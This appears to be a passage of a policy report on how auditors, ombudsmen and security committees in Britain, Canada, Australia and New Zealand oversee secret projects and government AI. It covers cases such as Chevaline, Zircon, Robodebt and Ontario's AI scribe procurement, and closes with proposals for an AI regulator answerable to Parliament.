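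Entrenchment also makes mistakes harder to correct. Victoria's auditor can be reappointed after seven years, which gives the auditor a reason to please the government, as Alberta's rules do. In 2006 the Public Accounts and Estimates Committee noticed another problem, that the auditor's term was about to expire just before a state election, but it proposed no change because any change would have needed a referendum. Twenty years later the audit office is asking for a single ten-year term, like the federal Auditor-General's, and voters would have to approve that too.

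## Secret state projects and the limits of parliamentary audit

A government can also keep its auditor's findings from Parliament by classifying the subject, without changing any statute. A state-run frontier AI project would probably be secret, at least in part, and the closest precedents are in defence. In the 1970s British governments spent much of £1 billion on a nuclear weapons upgrade before they told the House of Commons. The reporting rules that followed have mostly kept the auditor informed, but most members of parliament still learn little except that someone else has seen the papers.

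### Chevaline

Britain's nuclear force at the time consisted of American-built Polaris missiles on four submarines. The Soviet Union had put interceptors around Moscow that might shoot the warheads down. Chevaline was a British upgrade that used tougher warheads and a cloud of decoys to get past the interceptors.

The project started in 1972 under Edward Heath's Conservative government, with an expected cost of £175 million. Harold Wilson's Labour government took the main funding decisions in 1974, when the estimate was £240 million. Wilson and his successor, James Callaghan, confined discussion to a small group of ministers, some of whom had doubts. According to Scottish CND's *Unacceptable Damage* (2012), a campaign group's history of British nuclear targeting, by 1977 the Chancellor, Denis Healey, was unsure about spending more. The Foreign Secretary, David Owen, was arguing that Britain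 did not need the ability to destroy Moscow, which was the whole purpose of the upgrade. A parliamentary debate would have aired these arguments, but hardly anyone heard them and the work continued.

The money for Chevaline came out of a defence budget that Parliament approved in large blocks, so the yearly votes did not reveal it. Hansard (1982) records peers asking when Parliament had first heard of the project and which heading of the defence estimates had covered it. The minister, Viscount Trenchard, did not have the date and promised to write to them.

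On 24 January 1980, Francis Pym, Margaret Thatcher's Defence Secretary, told the Commons that the programme existed and would cost about £1,000 million. A week later he refused a member's request for yearly figures because they would reveal the project's timetable (Hansard, 1980). He added that development was nearly complete and that spending had passed its peak. Members could now debate the decision, but cancelling the project would have saved little.

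The Public Accounts Committee reported on Chevaline in 1982, and its next chair, Robert Sheldon, later summarised the findings for the House (Hansard, 1984). The cost had risen from £175 million to £530 million at 1972 prices, and the system was five years late. The committee objected that ministers had spent so much without accounting to Parliament for it, but took no position on whether Britain needed the weapon. Sheldon added that even members of the cabinet had been "completely unaware" of the project.

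The Ministry of Defence then began to give the committee information on defence projects that would cost more than £100 million over their lifetime, and the committee could ask the Comptroller and Auditor General to look further into any of them. The ministry also agreed in 1982 to tell the committee about secret projects costing more than £250 million.

Neither duty was in a statute. When the committee described the second one in 2024, it cited a 1987 Commons debate. Both also depended on cost, so a very dangerous project could fall outside them if it was cheap.

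### Zircon

Zircon was a satellite planned for GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, to intercept Soviet radio signals. The journalist Duncan Campbell learned about it while making the series *Secret Society* for BBC Scotland. He put the cost at £500 million and accused the government of breaking its promise to tell the Public Accounts Committee about such projects.

The government tried to stop Campbell. Nigel Lawson, then Chancellor, wrote in his memoirs that ministers "managed to lean on the BBC" to drop the programme, as quoted in a history on the Federation of American Scientists website. Campbell published the story in the *New Statesman* on 23 January 1987. Police then searched his home, the magazine's offices and BBC Scotland, and the Speaker stopped members from showing the film inside the House of Commons.

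Three people in a position to know denied that the ministry had broken the rule. Sir Edward du Cann, who chaired the Public Accounts Commission, had been told that the project was at a preliminary stage and had cost far less than the press had reported. Sheldon, who chaired the Public Accounts Committee, knew only of spending on defining the project. Sir Gordon Downey, the Comptroller and Auditor General, announced that his staff had followed Zircon from the start and that the ministry had not yet committed itself to a major project.

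Others disagreed. Dale Campbell-Savours, a Labour member, told the House that the editor of a space industry newsletter had heard in 1984 of a £500 million figure and a claim that the ministry had hidden the money in its procurement budget. If that was true, officials had misled Downey, who since 1983 had been an officer of the House with a legal right to the information. According to Hansard (1987), Campbell-Savours asked the Speaker to check that the auditor was getting correct figures, and the Speaker agreed.

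The dispute was partly about what the duty required. Campbell-Savours described a rule that covered projects whose *potential* cost was above £250 million. On that reading, the ministry should have reported Zircon as soon as it had an estimate of £500 million, but all three denials were about money the ministry had spent or committed. *Secret Society and Zircon*, a page on Campbell's website, lists an article in which Campbell argued that a supposed "get-out" clause exempting projects like Zircon did not work.

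The government cancelled the Zircon satellite in 1987 because of its cost, so it may never have spent anything near £500 million. On the narrower reading, the ministry probably kept its promise. The auditor also knew about Zircon while it was still being planned, an improvement on Chevaline. But the House had to take the word of three people who could not show their evidence. A rule that applies only once a ministry has committed a large sum would work poorly for AI, because researchers could do risky work on computers the state already owned, long before anyone signed a big contract.

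Downey had no access to the "secret Vote" of about £80 million a year for the intelligence services. The auditor now examines the agencies' accounts, although Parliament receives only a summary of them.

### The Hawkei certificate

Australian ministers removed part of the Auditor-General's report on the purchase of the Hawkei, even though the project was not secret. The Hawkei is a light armoured vehicle that Thales, a French-owned defence company, builds in Australia, and the government had announced an order for 1,100 of them at a cost of A$1.3 billion.

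The auditors had compared the Hawkei's cost with that of an American vehicle, the JLTV. In late 2017, Thales objected in letters to the Auditor-General, Grant Hehir, arguing that the comparison would unfairly harm its business and its suppliers. It also argued that the comparison had little value, because buying the Hawkei would bring Australia benefits that buying the American vehicle would not. These arguments appear in a document that Senator Rex Patrick later tabled in the Australian Parliament. Hehir considered whether publication was in the public interest, as the Act required, and told the company in January 2018 that he intended to publish.

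Thales then took legal action and asked the Attorney-General, Christian Porter, to intervene. Porter signed a certificate under section 37 of the Auditor-General Act on 28 June 2018, the date given in the copy of the audit that the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet released.

The certificate's grounds were harm to commercial interests and harm to security, defence or international relations. Mark Dreyfus, for the opposition, thought the second ground was a cover for the first. He pointed to Hehir's evidence about the work Hehir had done on the draft before it was ready in January. He also cited press reports that the missing material concerned whether Australia had got value for money after the government decided against an open tender. Dreyfus was a political opponent of Porter's, but the dates support him to some extent, since the request came from the manufacturer, not the army.

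Hehir published what remained in September 2018. The Australian National Audit Office's *Army Protected Mobility Vehicle Light* contains a "disclaimer of conclusion", in which he explained that the omissions were too significant for him to reach a proper overall finding. He sent a confidential report to the Prime Minister and three other ministers, but could not show it to Parliament. The certificate also caused a delay, and the Department of Defence kept buying the vehicles during the months when Porter was deciding.

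This was the first certificate under the 1997 Act. The Canberra Times' *Threat to audits as agencies push to redact reports* mentions a similar one in 1987, under an earlier law. The committee that oversees the auditor held two hearings and published *Issuing of a Certificate under section 37 of the Auditor-General Act 1997* (2019). The committee left several points for the next review of the Act, and Hehir asked Parliament to hold that review soon, according to The Canberra Times' *Auditor-General urges review after Porter's intervention on armoured vehicles*. The review led to no reform of section 37, and the government had still not responded to it by January 2026.

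Thales was entitled to object, and some commercial information deserves protection. But the auditor had already considered and rejected its objection, and the final decision then went to a minister in the government that had signed the contract. A company that built models for a state AI project could make the same complaint about an audit that compared its safety record with a competitor's.

### Telling one or two people

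State auditors employ staff with security clearances, so they can usually read classified files, but they have difficulty finding someone in Parliament to report to. Britain has relied on private arrangements with committee chairs. The Public Accounts Committee's *Scrutiny of sound financial practice across Government* (2024) lists several that have developed since the 1982 agreement. For example, the Treasury briefs the chairs of two committees about emergency support for banks. Departments must also notify the chairs about sensitive ministerial directions, which are written orders from a minister to proceed with spending despite an objection from the department's top official.

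The committee's members thought this was a poor substitute for scrutiny. A chair who hears a secret alone may not have the expertise to judge it, and cannot ask colleagues or staff for help. The chair also cannot write a report, and will find it hard to check a year later whether anything has improved. Some arrangements leave no record that a briefing took place, and under most arrangements the government informs Parliament without consulting it.

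The committee found two large areas that received very little scrutiny, because they were highly classified but outside the remit of the committee that oversees intelligence. One was the special forces, which the ministry planned to spend more than £1.1 billion supporting. The other was the Defence Nuclear Enterprise, the organisations and programmes that keep Britain's nuclear weapons in service. The ten-year forecast for spending on it had risen by 62 per cent in one year, to £99.5 billion.

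Members suspected that secret projects suffered the same delays and overspending as public ones, and Chevaline certainly did. They asked for a new committee, chosen by the House and supported by the National Audit Office, that could take evidence in private.

### A committee that reports to ministers

The government's first response was slow, and its own reporting on nuclear weapons got worse. *The Compelling Case for Scrutiny of DNE* (2026), by the nuclear disarmament group British Pugwash, points out that the ministry had published a yearly update on its nuclear programmes since 2011 but produced none for 2023 or 2024. The ministry also stopped saying when it expected some of the upgrades to enter service.

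Spending on the nuclear enterprise kept growing, reaching £10.9 billion in 2024–25, or 18 per cent of the defence budget. Nine of its programmes will each cost more than £10 billion over their lifetimes. West reported in *MPs press for scrutiny of rising nuclear spending* that the Public Accounts Committee complained the published information was "too vague" for Parliament to challenge.

In June 2026 ministers agreed to set up a committee. The UK Government's *Parliamentary scrutiny of the Defence Nuclear Enterprise* (2026) presents it as a response to the 2024 report. The Public Accounts Committee wanted the House to choose the new committee's members, but the government wants the Prime Minister to appoint them. The committee will meet only in private. In a letter to a House of Lords committee, the UK Government (2026) explained that the new committee will publish only a yearly summary of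 its work, in wording the government has agreed. Its findings will go only to the Prime Minister and the Defence Secretary.

The chair of the Lords committee wrote back, and two ministers, Jarvis and Campbell (2026), replied that the new body would not have the power to share information with other committees but could appoint specialist advisers, possibly including members of the Lords.

This is still better than briefing one person, because several members will be able to discuss what they hear, follow a programme for years and question officials about the auditor's classified reports. But if they discover another Chevaline, they will be able to tell only the ministers responsible for it. The plan has also moved slowly. Allison (2026), in *New UK Commons committee to scrutinise nuclear spending*, found ministers still working on it with Parliament in September, by which time the Defence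 Secretary had changed twice since the announcement. The House must approve the standing order that creates the committee, so members could insist on better terms, although the government has a majority.

### The Intelligence and Security Committee's staff

Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee oversees the intelligence agencies and related work in other departments. The Prime Minister nominates its nine members from both houses, the houses appoint them, and the members choose their own chair. The agencies must give the committee what it asks for unless a minister refuses, and the Prime Minister can remove material from its reports on security grounds.

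The Intelligence and Security Committee has recently had trouble over its staff, who work within the Cabinet Office, a department that the committee partly oversees. In 2013 the government agreed that the committee's office should move out, and promised safeguards until it did. Before the 2024 election the committee decided to move its office out and asked for a modest increase in staff. In May 2025 it said that the safeguards had been "comprehensively dismantled" and that its resources had not increased since 2013, while the agencies had grown very fast (Intelligence and Security Committee, 2025).

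The Intelligence and Security Committee has the equivalent of 15.1 full-time staff and £1.84 million a year to oversee agencies that spend billions, according to its *ISC Annual Report 2023–2025 Press Notice* (2025), published that December. The committee called the situation critical, but was encouraged that ministers accepted the need for independence and were looking for a solution.

In April 2026 Dan Jarvis, then a Cabinet Office minister, answered a member's question about extra staff and a new memorandum of understanding, the document that sets out which parts of government the committee covers. He said the department had agreed to at least some of what the committee wanted, according to Parallel Parliament's *Intelligence and Security Committee* (2026).

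In February the Commons voted to demand certain papers from the government, some of them sensitive, and the Intelligence and Security Committee (2026) took on the unusual task of examining them. It agreed with the Cabinet Office on how to do this, and on 5 March it considered a passage that the government wanted to remove from one document. The passage was removed only after the committee's parliamentarians had read it and agreed. Australia's auditor had no comparable body to decide what should be removed from the Hawkei report.

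### Committees and inspectors in the four countries

Canada, Australia and New Zealand also have security committees made up of members of parliament. All four countries have full-time inspectors as well, usually lawyers or former judges, who see more than the committees do. Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency, created in 2019, is a panel with its own staff. The cabinet appoints the panel's members after the Prime Minister has consulted the other parties.

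| Body | Who controls its staff | What it may see | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain: Intelligence and Security Committee | Cabinet Office | What it requests, unless a minister refuses | Prime Minister can remove material |
| Britain: Investigatory Powers Commissioner | Commissioner, with Home Office money | Whatever an inspection requires | Prime Minister can remove material |
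| Canada: National Security and Intelligence Committee of Parliamentarians | A secretariat whose head the cabinet appoints | Most classified material, but no cabinet confidences; ministers can refuse some requests | Prime Minister can order cuts |
| Canada: National Security and Intelligence Review Agency | A secretariat whose head the cabinet appoints | Everything except cabinet confidences | The agency, after consulting departments on security |
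| Australia: Parliamentary Joint Committee on Intelligence and Security | Parliament | Administration and spending, but not operations | The committee, after ministers check for secrets |
| Australia: Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security | Inspector-General | All agency records and premises | A minister can cut the annual report |
| New Zealand: Intelligence and Security Committee | Prime Minister's department | What agency heads release, or the Prime Minister orders them to | The committee, without sensitive material |
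| New Zealand: Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security | Inspector-General, with justice ministry money | All agency records and premises | Inspector-General, after a security check |

The committees are closer to the executive than one might expect from their names. Canada's is not legally a committee of Parliament, and the cabinet appoints its members. The Prime Minister chairs New Zealand's, although the Leader of the Opposition also has a seat. Australia's has parliamentary staff, but it may not examine operations, the activity people most want checked.

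The inspectors are better placed to find things out. An Australian inspector-general can enter an agency's premises, inspect its files and question its staff under oath. Canada's review agency decides for itself which records it needs, and departments cannot withhold them by claiming legal privilege. However, the review agency cannot see cabinet confidences, the category of document that the government withheld from the Auditor General over Petro-Canada.

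Inspectors lack a reliable way to inform Parliament. Australia has a partial remedy. When a minister cuts material from the Inspector-General's annual report, the Leader of the Opposition must receive the full version in confidence. At least one politician outside the government then knows what was cut, but faces the same difficulties as a committee chair who hears a secret alone.

New Zealand shows that an inspector can have some of the protections of an officer of Parliament and still handle secrets. The House recommends who should be Inspector-General, and the Governor-General can remove that person only at the House's request.

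Britain, Canada and New Zealand also let a watchdog block some secret activities before they happen. In Britain, judges who work with the Investigatory Powers Commissioner must approve most warrants for intrusive surveillance before agencies can use them. Canada's Intelligence Commissioner, a retired judge, must likewise approve certain ministerial authorisations. Under New Zealand's Intelligence and Security Act 2017, the minister and a former judge, called a Commissioner of Intelligence Warrants, must jointly issue the warrants that agencies need to spy on New Zealanders. None of these judges is an officer of parliament. They can only apply the tests that a statute sets, but few auditors have a similar power to block something in advance. Parliament could in principle require the same kind of approval before a state laboratory trained or released a dangerous model, if it could write a test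 for the approver to apply.

Which of these bodies would inspect a secret AI project depends a good deal on where the government puts it. In Britain, a project inside GCHQ would come under the Intelligence and Security Committee. The same project in the Ministry of Defence might not, and the planned nuclear committee would have no authority over it. Canada's Parliament avoided this problem in 2019 by giving a new review agency authority over national security work in any federal department. The earlier review bodies had each covered a single agency and could not follow an operation into another.

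## How audit offices and ombudsmen have examined AI and automated decisions

Most of the AI that governments use is not secret, and since 2024 auditors in Britain, Canada and Australia have reported on how public bodies buy it, who approves it and whether staff use it safely. They have mostly checked policies, contracts and other people's test results, and have rarely tested a system themselves. Ombudsmen have also investigated automated decisions. In the worst Australian case, the Robodebt scheme, the government kept raising unlawful debts for more than two years after the Ombudsman reported on it.

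### Ontario's audit

The most detailed of these audits is *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government*, which Ontario's Auditor General, Shelley Spence, published on 12 May 2026. From January to November 2025, her staff interviewed officials, checked a selection of AI projects against the province's AI directive, and read the paperwork from a large purchase of medical software. They also used data that the ministry in charge of AI already collected on which websites civil servants visited.

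Between April and August 2025, about 12,000 civil servants visited roughly 400 AI websites. The auditors counted 244 of these sites as unsafe because they scored five or lower on the zero-to-ten scale used by Microsoft Defender, a security product. The government had approved only one generative AI website, Microsoft Copilot Chat, which accounted for about 6 per cent of staff's use of popular generative AI sites. A voluntary course on the risks had reached 1,800 of 55,000 employees.

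The auditors found that personal records could have leaked. They could not confirm that any had, because the ministry could see which sites people visited but not what they typed or uploaded there.

Their findings on AI scribes are more worrying. A scribe is a program that listens to a medical appointment and drafts the doctor's notes. Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, wanted a list of approved products, so it sent every bidder the same two recordings of simulated appointments. Medical evaluators then checked the notes that the bidders sent back. Among the 20 vendors that Supply Ontario went on to approve:

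- 12 had recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed;
- nine had invented something, such as a blood test that nobody had mentioned;
- 17 had missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two notes.

Every approved vendor had made at least one of these kinds of error. Spence's staff found that the way Supply Ontario scored the bids explained much of this.

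| What Supply Ontario scored | Maximum points | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Presence in Ontario | 159 | 30% |
| Privacy and legal controls, including bias | 130 | 25% |
| Security | 93 | 18% |
| Willingness to accept the standard contract | 53 | 10% |
| Format of the notes | 47 | 9% |
| Interface, training and price | 28 | 5% |
| Accuracy of the notes | 20 | 4% |

A vendor needed 371 of the 530 points to pass, with no minimum score for any single criterion. It could have scored zero for accuracy, security and bias controls and still earned as many as 407 points. The evaluators also did not watch the vendors produce their notes. Vendors had to sign a statement that they had not edited the notes, but they could have run a recording several times and submitted the best result.

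The auditors found all of this in the bids, the evaluators' comments and the scoring sheet, the kind of papers they ask for when a government buys anything, and did not need to know how a scribe works. They used the same approach on a planned service that will check people's identities online with facial recognition. The vendor had tested it on 214 people in 2022 and had itself said the group was too small, but the ministry had not challenged the results.

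Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible, replied that doctors make the final decisions and that the errors came up in testing, not in real appointments, according to CP24's *Ontario AI used to take notes in medical appointments ‘hallucinated’ in testing*. He added that scribes save doctors about five hours of clerical work a week. Both points are fair, and the audit does not show how often scribes make mistakes in real appointments. But Supply Ontario had approved the products that made these errors, and the software did not require doctors to confirm that they had checked a note.

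The ministry accepted all the recommendations addressed to it and says it has since blocked high-risk websites. Supply Ontario agreed to set minimum scores but refused to give accuracy, security and bias more weight. The minimum scores should fix the worst of the problem if they are high enough. Spence has not yet verified the ministry's account of its progress but plans to in a follow-up after two years.

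### Britain's slower start

Britain's auditors took up the subject earlier, when departments had much less AI to audit. The National Audit Office's *Use of artificial intelligence in government* (2024) surveyed 89 public bodies, and 87 replied. Only 37 per cent used any AI, typically for one or two tasks, while 70 per cent were piloting or planning it. The same share said a lack of skills was holding them back. The office warned that the government's draft plan for spreading AI through the public sector did not yet specify who had overall responsibility for the plan or how the government would fund it.

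The Public Accounts Committee held its own inquiry and reported in March 2025. Members worried about old computer systems and poor data, and noted that about half of the digital and data jobs in the civil service's 2024 recruitment campaigns had gone unfilled.

These reports assessed whether the government was ready for AI. The National Audit Office's *Good practice guide for organisations using AI* (2026), published in May, assumes that public bodies already have it, often because a supplier has built it into ordinary office software. The guide is for the committees that oversee risk inside these bodies, and suggests questions they could put to managers, such as how the managers will decide to stop a pilot, or whether anyone has checked that the data are fit for purpose.

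The guide says AI can make single tasks faster, but the office has seen little evidence that this produces large savings for a whole organisation. A few minutes saved on each task rarely add up to a useful block of time, and a faster draft may still have to wait for the same approvals. The guide also warns that people outside government will use AI and could overwhelm a department with automated applications. The advice is sensible, but it is not binding and contains no findings about any particular system.

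In August the National Audit Office published a plan for its own work, *The NAO's AI Strategy* (2026), which describes five stages in learning to audit AI.

| Period | What the office expects to be doing |
|---|---|
| From 2025 | Building basic methods and skills |
| 2026–2027 | Producing a small number of case studies |
| 2027–2029 | Considering AI routinely where it affects services, finances or major programmes |
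| 2030–2035 | Auditing AI as a normal part of its work, with established methods |
| 2035 onwards | Adapting its methods as AI changes |

The office is therefore at an early stage by its own account. Its dates are not entirely consistent, because under a list of actions in the same document auditors would treat AI-enabled services as routine from 2028–29. Either date might be soon enough for software that sorts a department's letters, but both are late for frontier AI, since developers are likely to release several more generations of models before 2030.

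The National Audit Office plans to give all its staff basic AI training this year and to set up a working group on audit methods. It also intends to recruit specialists, but does not say how many or what it would pay them. It wants to start discussions with Parliament in 2027–28 about how AI affects its remit. Those discussions could matter more than the training, because the office may have no legal right to test a model.

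### Six questions for a chatbot

Canada's federal auditors have tested an AI system directly. The test was a small part of the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025), an audit of how well the tax agency answers the public. Auditors put six tax questions to Charlie, the chatbot on the agency's website, and it answered two correctly. Other AI tools publicly available online answered five of the six correctly.

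According to CFJC Today's *AI experts say CRA must fix human responses before pursuing AI* (2025), Charlie was an old-fashioned chatbot that followed fixed rules, whereas newer tools generate their own text. The agency's human staff also performed poorly, giving accurate answers to only 17 per cent of the general questions about individual taxes that auditors asked by telephone.

Six questions are too few to measure a chatbot's accuracy. The agency's testers had once put Charlie's accuracy at 70 per cent, according to *The CRA spent $18M on 'Charlie,' a new tax information chatbot* (2025), from the website Unpublished. If that figure was right and the questions were typical, Charlie would still have had about a 7 per cent chance of answering no more than two of the six correctly. The audit gives good reason to doubt the agency's figure but does not disprove it. A few hundred questions would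 have settled whether it was right, and asking them could have taken less time than the auditors' 167 telephone calls.

The audit came out on 21 October 2025. Ministers thanked the auditors that day in a Canada Revenue Agency statement, *The Minister of Finance and National Revenue and the Secretary of State* (2025), and pointed to a 100-day plan to improve service that they had ordered in September. In November the agency turned Charlie into a generative chatbot, and said its tests before release suggested an accuracy of about 90 per cent. Within weeks of the audit, its result applied to a version of Charlie that the public could no longer use, and the only accuracy figure for the new version came from the agency.

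In early November 2026, the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Our work* listed the coming federal audits, and none had AI in its title. AI may still come up in an audit of another subject, as Charlie did.

### The Australian tax office

The Australian National Audit Office's first audit devoted to the governance of AI, *Governance of Artificial Intelligence at the Australian Taxation Office* (2025), examined how the tax office approves, builds and monitors AI models. The tax office had 43 models of its own in use in May 2024. Among other things, it uses AI to identify taxpayers who may be breaking the rules, so a biased model could lead the office to investigate the wrong people.

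The Australian Taxation Office had an ethics procedure for its AI models, but had not completed the required assessments for 74 per cent of them. The Australian National Audit Office looked more closely at 14 models that had gone into use since July 2023, and found no evidence that anyone was regularly monitoring how well they performed. The auditors called the arrangements "partly effective", which seems too favourable. The tax office accepted all seven recommendations (Australian Taxation Office, *ATO welcomes ANAO audit report on Governance of AI*, 2025). It had already begun work on a monitoring system, due by December 2026.

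Auditors cannot tell whether a model is biased just by checking whether an assessment of it was completed. To find out, they would have had to run the models on test cases or compare their predictions with what investigators later found. Caralee McLiesh, the Auditor-General, acknowledged this in her foreword, writing that her office would concentrate on governance while it learned to do more technical audits, which would take investment. It is unclear where the money will come from, since the office has been running at a loss for years.

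It has also been cautious about using AI itself. Brookes reported in *‘We need to learn how those machines work’* that the office had ruled out AI for consequential decisions and would not use generative tools until it had thoroughly assessed the risks. That caution protects the quality of its audits but gives auditors less practice with the technology they have to examine.

Other Australian public bodies seem no further ahead than the tax office. Of 56 federal bodies that reported using AI in 2023–24, 36 had policies for governing it and 15 had policies for checking it, according to audit figures in *AI governance in government*, an article by the law firm Mallesons. In March 2025 the federal parliament's audit committee called for a single AI framework for the whole government (Department of the House of Representatives, *Audit Committee recommends whole of government framework for AI use*,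 2025). The Australian National Audit Office followed its audit of the tax office with one of the health department's management of AI, published on 21 September 2026.

New South Wales auditors recently examined ten state agencies that make significant use of AI. All ten kept an AI register, but only four recorded the AI they had formally assessed, according to IDM's *NSW Agencies Cannot Say What AI They Run*. A register is useful because an auditor can't choose to inspect a system without knowing it exists.

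### How Robodebt created false debts

Robodebt used arithmetic, not advanced AI, which the Australian government applied automatically to hundreds of thousands of people who had received welfare benefits. A person's benefit depended on their earnings in each fortnight, but the tax office gave the welfare department only a total for the year, or for a period of employment. If that total did not match what the person had reported, the department asked them to explain. If they did not reply, or could not find old payslips, the system spread the total evenly across the fortnights and recalculated the benefit.

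An invented case with simplified rates shows the problem. A woman is out of work for the first 13 fortnights of a year and receives a benefit of $600 a fortnight. She then finds a job, stops claiming, and earns $2,000 a fortnight for the remaining 13. The rules reduce the benefit by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $200 in a fortnight.

Her income for the year is 13 × $2,000, or $26,000. Averaging that over 26 fortnights gives $1,000 for each one, including those when she earned nothing.

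| While she was claiming | What happened | What the average implies |
|---|---|---|
| Income per fortnight | $0 | $1,000 |
| Reduction in benefit | $0 | $400 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | $600 | $200 |
| Benefit due over 13 fortnights | $7,800 | $2,600 |

She received $7,800 and was entitled to all of it. The system calculated that she was due only $2,600 and issued a demand for the other $5,200, to which the department could add a 10 per cent recovery fee. Averaging is reliable only when income is steady, and many people claim benefits because their income is unsteady.

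Officials had used averages before, but they had usually investigated by hand and could ask employers for records. Automation removed most of that work and left the person who received the letter to disprove the debt. The department went from following up about 20,000 cases a year to sending about 20,000 letters a week in late 2016.

### What the Ombudsman missed

After many complaints, the Commonwealth Ombudsman opened an investigation in January 2017. In a report published that April, the Ombudsman criticised the department's confusing letters and poor support for people who received them, and recommended improvements. But the Ombudsman accepted that the debts were accurate on the information the department had at the time, and gave no opinion on whether averaging was a lawful way to establish a debt.

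The scheme was not lawful. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled that an average did not prove that a person owed anything. The department neither appealed nor changed the scheme, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level. The government conceded the point only in November 2019, in a Federal Court case brought by Deanna Amato, whom it had pursued for a debt. In 2020 it promised to refund about $720 million.

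A royal commission under Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, reported in July 2023. It called the scheme "crude and cruel" and heard evidence about people who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices. It found that lawyers in the social services department had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging in this way did not comply with the law.

The commission concluded that officials in the two departments responsible had misled the Ombudsman's office during its investigation. After the investigation, the government cited the Ombudsman's report as evidence that the scheme was sound. Holmes recommended a legal duty on department heads and their staff to use their best endeavours to help the Ombudsman.

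The Ombudsman already had the power to demand documents, but that power is of limited use when investigators do not know which document matters and officials are not candid with them. Still, the office bears some of the blame. It knew that the scheme relied on averages, and a single set of payslips like those in the example would have shown its staff, without help from programmers, that the debts could be false. They should have asked whether the calculation was lawful and refused to call the results accurate until they had an answer.

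Robodebt might have ended sooner without the Ombudsman's report, because ministers would have found the scheme harder to defend. An overseer of frontier AI could do similar harm by approving a developer's paperwork without examining the model, since the developer could then present the approval as proof of safety.

### Skills, pay and speed

Auditors can examine much of government AI with the methods they already have. Spence's staff could see that Supply Ontario had undervalued accuracy, and Hogan's could measure the quality of tax advice by asking tax questions. Auditors can also check what a system cost, whether the department followed its own rules, and whether the promised savings appeared. For a state AI project, they could find out whether managers had skipped a safety test or ignored its result.

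None of the audits described here tried to test a frontier model for dangerous behaviour, such as helping someone build a weapon or deceiving the people in charge of it. In Britain, the AI Security Institute does that kind of testing. Even an audit of military AI can focus on management rather than the systems themselves. *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, covers the US defence department, which has 378 reported uses of AI, including automatic target recognition. Its recommendations concern roles, meetings and staffing.

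To test a frontier model properly, an audit office would need people who can design experiments, enough computing power to run them, and access to a version of the model without the safeguards in the public release. The people may be the hardest to get. Leading AI companies pay experienced researchers far more than the head of Britain's National Audit Office earns. Some specialists will accept lower pay to do public work, but an office that relied on two or three of them could lose most of its expertise within a month if they left.

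An audit office could hire a private firm, as auditors often do for specialist work. But the firms that know most about frontier models tend to work for the companies that build them, much as the accounting firms in Kennett's Victoria sold services to the departments they audited. The office could also borrow experts from the AI Security Institute, but those experts work for a ministry, and the audit might concern a project that ministers were running.

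Audits are also slow, and better pay would only partly solve that. Ontario's figures on unsafe websites were nine months old when Spence published them. The Australian auditors counted the tax office's models in May 2024 and reported in February 2025. Such delays are tolerable for a purchasing rule that may last for years, but a developer can replace a model before the report comes out. Auditors could partly make up for this by publishing small tests every few months, like the one on Charlie but with many more questions, and leaving the full audit for later.

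## Proposals for an AI regulator that answers to Parliament

Politicians and campaigners in Canada and Britain have proposed several AI regulators since 2022 and called almost all of them independent. But most of the plans would put the regulator under a minister, or leave open who would appoint and pay its head. The most direct calls for an officer of Parliament came from witnesses in Ottawa discussing a bill that lapsed in January 2025. In Britain, two parliamentary committees asked for new powers over AI developers in autumn 2026, but focused much more on what the powers should be than on who should control the people using them.

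### Canada's AI and Data Commissioner

In June 2022 Justin Trudeau's government introduced Bill C-27, which combined a new privacy law for business with an Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. The AI part would have covered "high-impact" systems, a category ministers meant to define later. Companies responsible for such a system would have had to assess and reduce the risk of harm and bias, and keep records of what they did. The Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry could have demanded those records or ordered an audit. If a system posed a serious risk of imminent harm, the minister could have ordered the company to stop using it.

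The bill also let the minister designate a senior official of the industry department as AI and Data Commissioner, to help enforce the Act. The minister could delegate any power to the commissioner except the power to make regulations. The delegated powers might have allowed the commissioner to stop a dangerous system, but the minister could take them back. The commissioner would have had no fixed term, no protection from dismissal and no separate budget, and the minister did not have to fill the post.

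Critics objected mainly to the choice of department. The industry department promotes Canadian business, including AI companies, so a commissioner who ordered a promising firm to withdraw its main product would have been working against one of the department's goals. New Zealand's old Commission for the Environment had a similar conflict.

The commissioner would also have had no authority over the government's own AI. The bill excluded federal institutions, along with systems controlled by the defence minister or the heads of the main intelligence agencies. The Act would therefore not have covered a frontier AI project run by the Canadian state, however independent the commissioner was.

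The government explained its choice in a 2023 guide to the bill. It expected early enforcement decisions to shape policy, so it wanted enforcement and policy officials to work closely together under the minister. It also thought a separate statutory post would let the commissioner build up expertise. This was a fair argument for the first few years, when nobody knew which systems would need regulating, but the bill set no date for the commissioner to become independent.

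The House of Commons industry committee heard witnesses on the bill in 2023 and 2024. One of them, Alexander Jarvie, called some independence from the ministry "imperative", according to openparliament.ca. He thought a parliamentary officer sounded like a good way to provide it, because someone outside the ministry would then enforce the rules. Brad Vis, a Conservative member, asked other witnesses about the idea and noted that earlier panels had also discussed it, according to openparliament.ca.

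Rachel Curran of Meta also liked the idea of a commissioner who reported to Parliament. In the same testimony (openparliament.ca), she objected to provisions that would let the commissioner audit a company remotely and see its users' data, a power she called unprecedented in liberal democracies. Moving the commissioner to Parliament would not have met that objection, since an officer of Parliament with a strong access right would see the same data. Meta's support is weak evidence that the idea was good, because the commissioner would regulate Meta, but it shows that the idea appealed to more than the ministry's usual critics.

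The privacy half of the bill undermined the government's position, because it would have let the Privacy Commissioner, an officer of Parliament, order companies to change their practices and recommend fines to a new tribunal. The government was therefore willing to let one officer of Parliament give orders to business, while it kept AI under a minister.

François-Philippe Champagne, the industry minister, sent the committee a long set of amendments in November 2023. They described the commissioner's powers in more detail but left the post in his department. Some campaigners wanted the government to start again. In its *AIDA Priority Recommendations Package*, OpenMedia urged the committee to remove the AI part from the bill and hold a full public consultation, and complained that neither the bill nor the amendments mentioned Indigenous peoples' rights over their data.

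The committee spent most of 2024 on the privacy half and had not reached the AI part when Trudeau prorogued Parliament in January 2025, which killed the whole bill. Mark Carney's government appointed a minister for AI, Evan Solomon, who said in June 2025 that Canada would put less emphasis on warnings and regulation.

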